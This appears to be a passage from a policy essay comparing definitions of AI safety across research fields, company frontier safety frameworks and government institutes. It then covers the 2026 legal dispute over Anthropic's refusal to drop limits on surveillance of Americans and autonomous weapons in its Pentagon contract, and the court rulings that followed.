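| Can a paper belong to both fields? | No | Its risks can come from both lists | Yes, as "mixed" |
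| Main result | Safety papers almost never mention race | The fields share seven kinds of risk | 83% of links stay within a field |

The three results are compatible. People can study the same problem without working together, and giving each paper a single class hides overlap that multiple labels would show. The studies also mean different things by "safety". Silva and Oduro compared their first-stage labels with Roytburg and Miller's on 4,317 papers that both pairs had classified. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but for only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller called safety. Silva and Oduro had put 31% of those safety papers in their class for the reliability of ordinary models. They had put another 32% in their class for everything else because they judged that these papers used safety terms in a different sense.

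### What companies promise to test for

The definition that Silva and Oduro used comes largely from frontier safety frameworks, developers' published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Under most of these frameworks, the developer tests whether a new model can, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If it can, the developer must add protections or hold the model back. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no trigger for even large differences in how a model treats racial groups.

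They found two exceptions. The chip maker NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a compulsory ethics committee review. Cohere, a Canadian developer, includes harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, such as discriminatory outcomes. Neither description clearly covers accurate surveillance. For example, a government that correctly identified every protester, under a law that allowed it, would not be discriminating unlawfully.

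Developers have a reasonable defence for leaving bias out of their frameworks. A capability threshold suits a danger that appears only when models become capable enough, whereas small, weak models already show bias based on people's dialect. Companies can deal with bias through ordinary testing, and discrimination law applies whatever a framework covers. This defence is weaker for surveillance, because some surveillance abilities increase as models become more capable. For instance, a developer could set a threshold for identifying anonymous accounts and test each new model against it using Lermen and colleagues' method.

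Lawmakers have begun to copy the frameworks' boundary. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Wrongful arrests after face searches would not qualify, however many there were, because each is a separate incident.

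Besides their frameworks, developers have usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. These policies often restrict surveillance, and OpenAI has banned accounts for breaking such rules. But a usage policy takes effect only after release and depends on the company noticing what its customers do, whereas a framework can stop a company from releasing a model.

### What governments ask their institutes to study

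The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a broader definition than the companies do. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The January 2025 edition had separate sections on bias and on privacy, so Roytburg and Miller exaggerate when they say it largely neglected bias. The 2026 edition keeps the three groups but concentrates on risks emerging from the most capable systems. It has no separate section on bias or privacy but adds one on human autonomy.

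Britain narrowed its definition more openly. When its AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, its plans included testing models for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

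British officials continued to measure bias in some AI systems. The National Physical Laboratory, which belongs to the same ministry as the institute, tested the national police face search, and the Home Office published the results ten months after the change of name. The change is therefore weak evidence of whether the government tests its police software. It matters more for language models, because the institute gets early access to new ones and is well placed to find out how they treat different groups.

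In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST, the US federal standards agency, had dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI plan, published in July, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

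Britain dropped bias when it narrowed its idea of safety. American officials treated safety and fairness as parts of the same unwelcome agenda. People who worry about bias and people who worry about catastrophe both lost official support there, so one side's loss is not always the other's gain.

### Anthropic's limit on watching Americans

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a developer could write a limit on surveillance into a government contract. Anthropic makes the Claude language models and campaigns publicly for AI safety. The facts here come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists what neither side disputed.

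American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

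Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see directly how the Pentagon used its models. Outsiders could see even less. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that *The Intercept* had to sue to obtain.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The company also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove that risk of error, but Amodei's argument is about power and would apply even to a model that never made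 a mistake.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all his department's AI contracts include the "any lawful use" term. In a section of his memorandum on "Responsible AI", he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to get Claude without the restrictions.

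Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer then gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

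Government lawyers later described narrower consequences for contractors. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court, as the company explained in its appeal brief (2026).

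| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Next step | Expected government appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

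In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She found the evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and the government had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger.

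Her ruling didn't give Anthropic a right to impose its terms on the Pentagon, which she said was free to choose another supplier. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that she left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology count as protected speech.

The majority of the appeals court in Washington, by contrast, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. The ruling did not overturn Lin's, because this case concerned a separate law.

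Anthropic then asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion still stood when he was writing on 20 November.

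The Pentagon wasn't waiting for the courts, and by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The limit kept Claude out of one kind of surveillance but lost Anthropic its place in military work. It did not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purpose.

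### Who should decide, and whom the limit protects

Hegseth told Anthropic that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, makes a fuller version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on an important technology creates a risk for the military even if it never intends sabotage.

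This is a serious argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, and a company with different politics might attach conditions that Anthropic's supporters would hate. But the argument is a much better reason to choose a supplier without conditions than to punish one that has them. "Veto" also overstates the power Anthropic had. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model can't block a particular operation, although it can refuse to renew a contract or supply a newer version.

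The Pentagon's term, "all lawful uses," also depends on the law being adequate. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. The term would let them analyze any data they had lawfully bought with a language model, which is useful for surveillance because it is cheap to run. If Congress restricted those purchases, the Pentagon's term and Anthropic's would differ much less. Until it does, whether agencies can use models this way depends on contracts, which a different administration or board could change.

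Critics object that Anthropic's limit leaves out people outside the United States, who are about 96% of humanity. The omission was deliberate, because the same policy expressly allowed foreign intelligence work. The company's explanation also referred to "U.S. persons", which in American intelligence law mainly means citizens and permanent residents. That term would exclude many of the immigrants ICE looks for, even though they live in the country.

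One argument for the limit is that domestic surveillance is especially dangerous to democracy. A government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns against voters, journalists and opponents, which makes it harder to remove. Amodei made this kind of argument in a January 2026 essay that called for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". American law draws a similar line by letting intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

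That defence doesn't fit Anthropic's worry about error. If Claude might gather more than its user intended, it might do so to someone in Karachi as easily as to someone in Chicago, and the person in Karachi has fewer ways to complain. The defence also doesn't help people whose own governments receive American intelligence and use it against them. A limit meant to protect everyone would have to apply regardless of nationality and depend on what the surveillance does, such as whether it covers whole populations without individual suspicion. The Pentagon would be even less likely to accept such a limit, because gathering foreign intelligence in bulk is part of its job.
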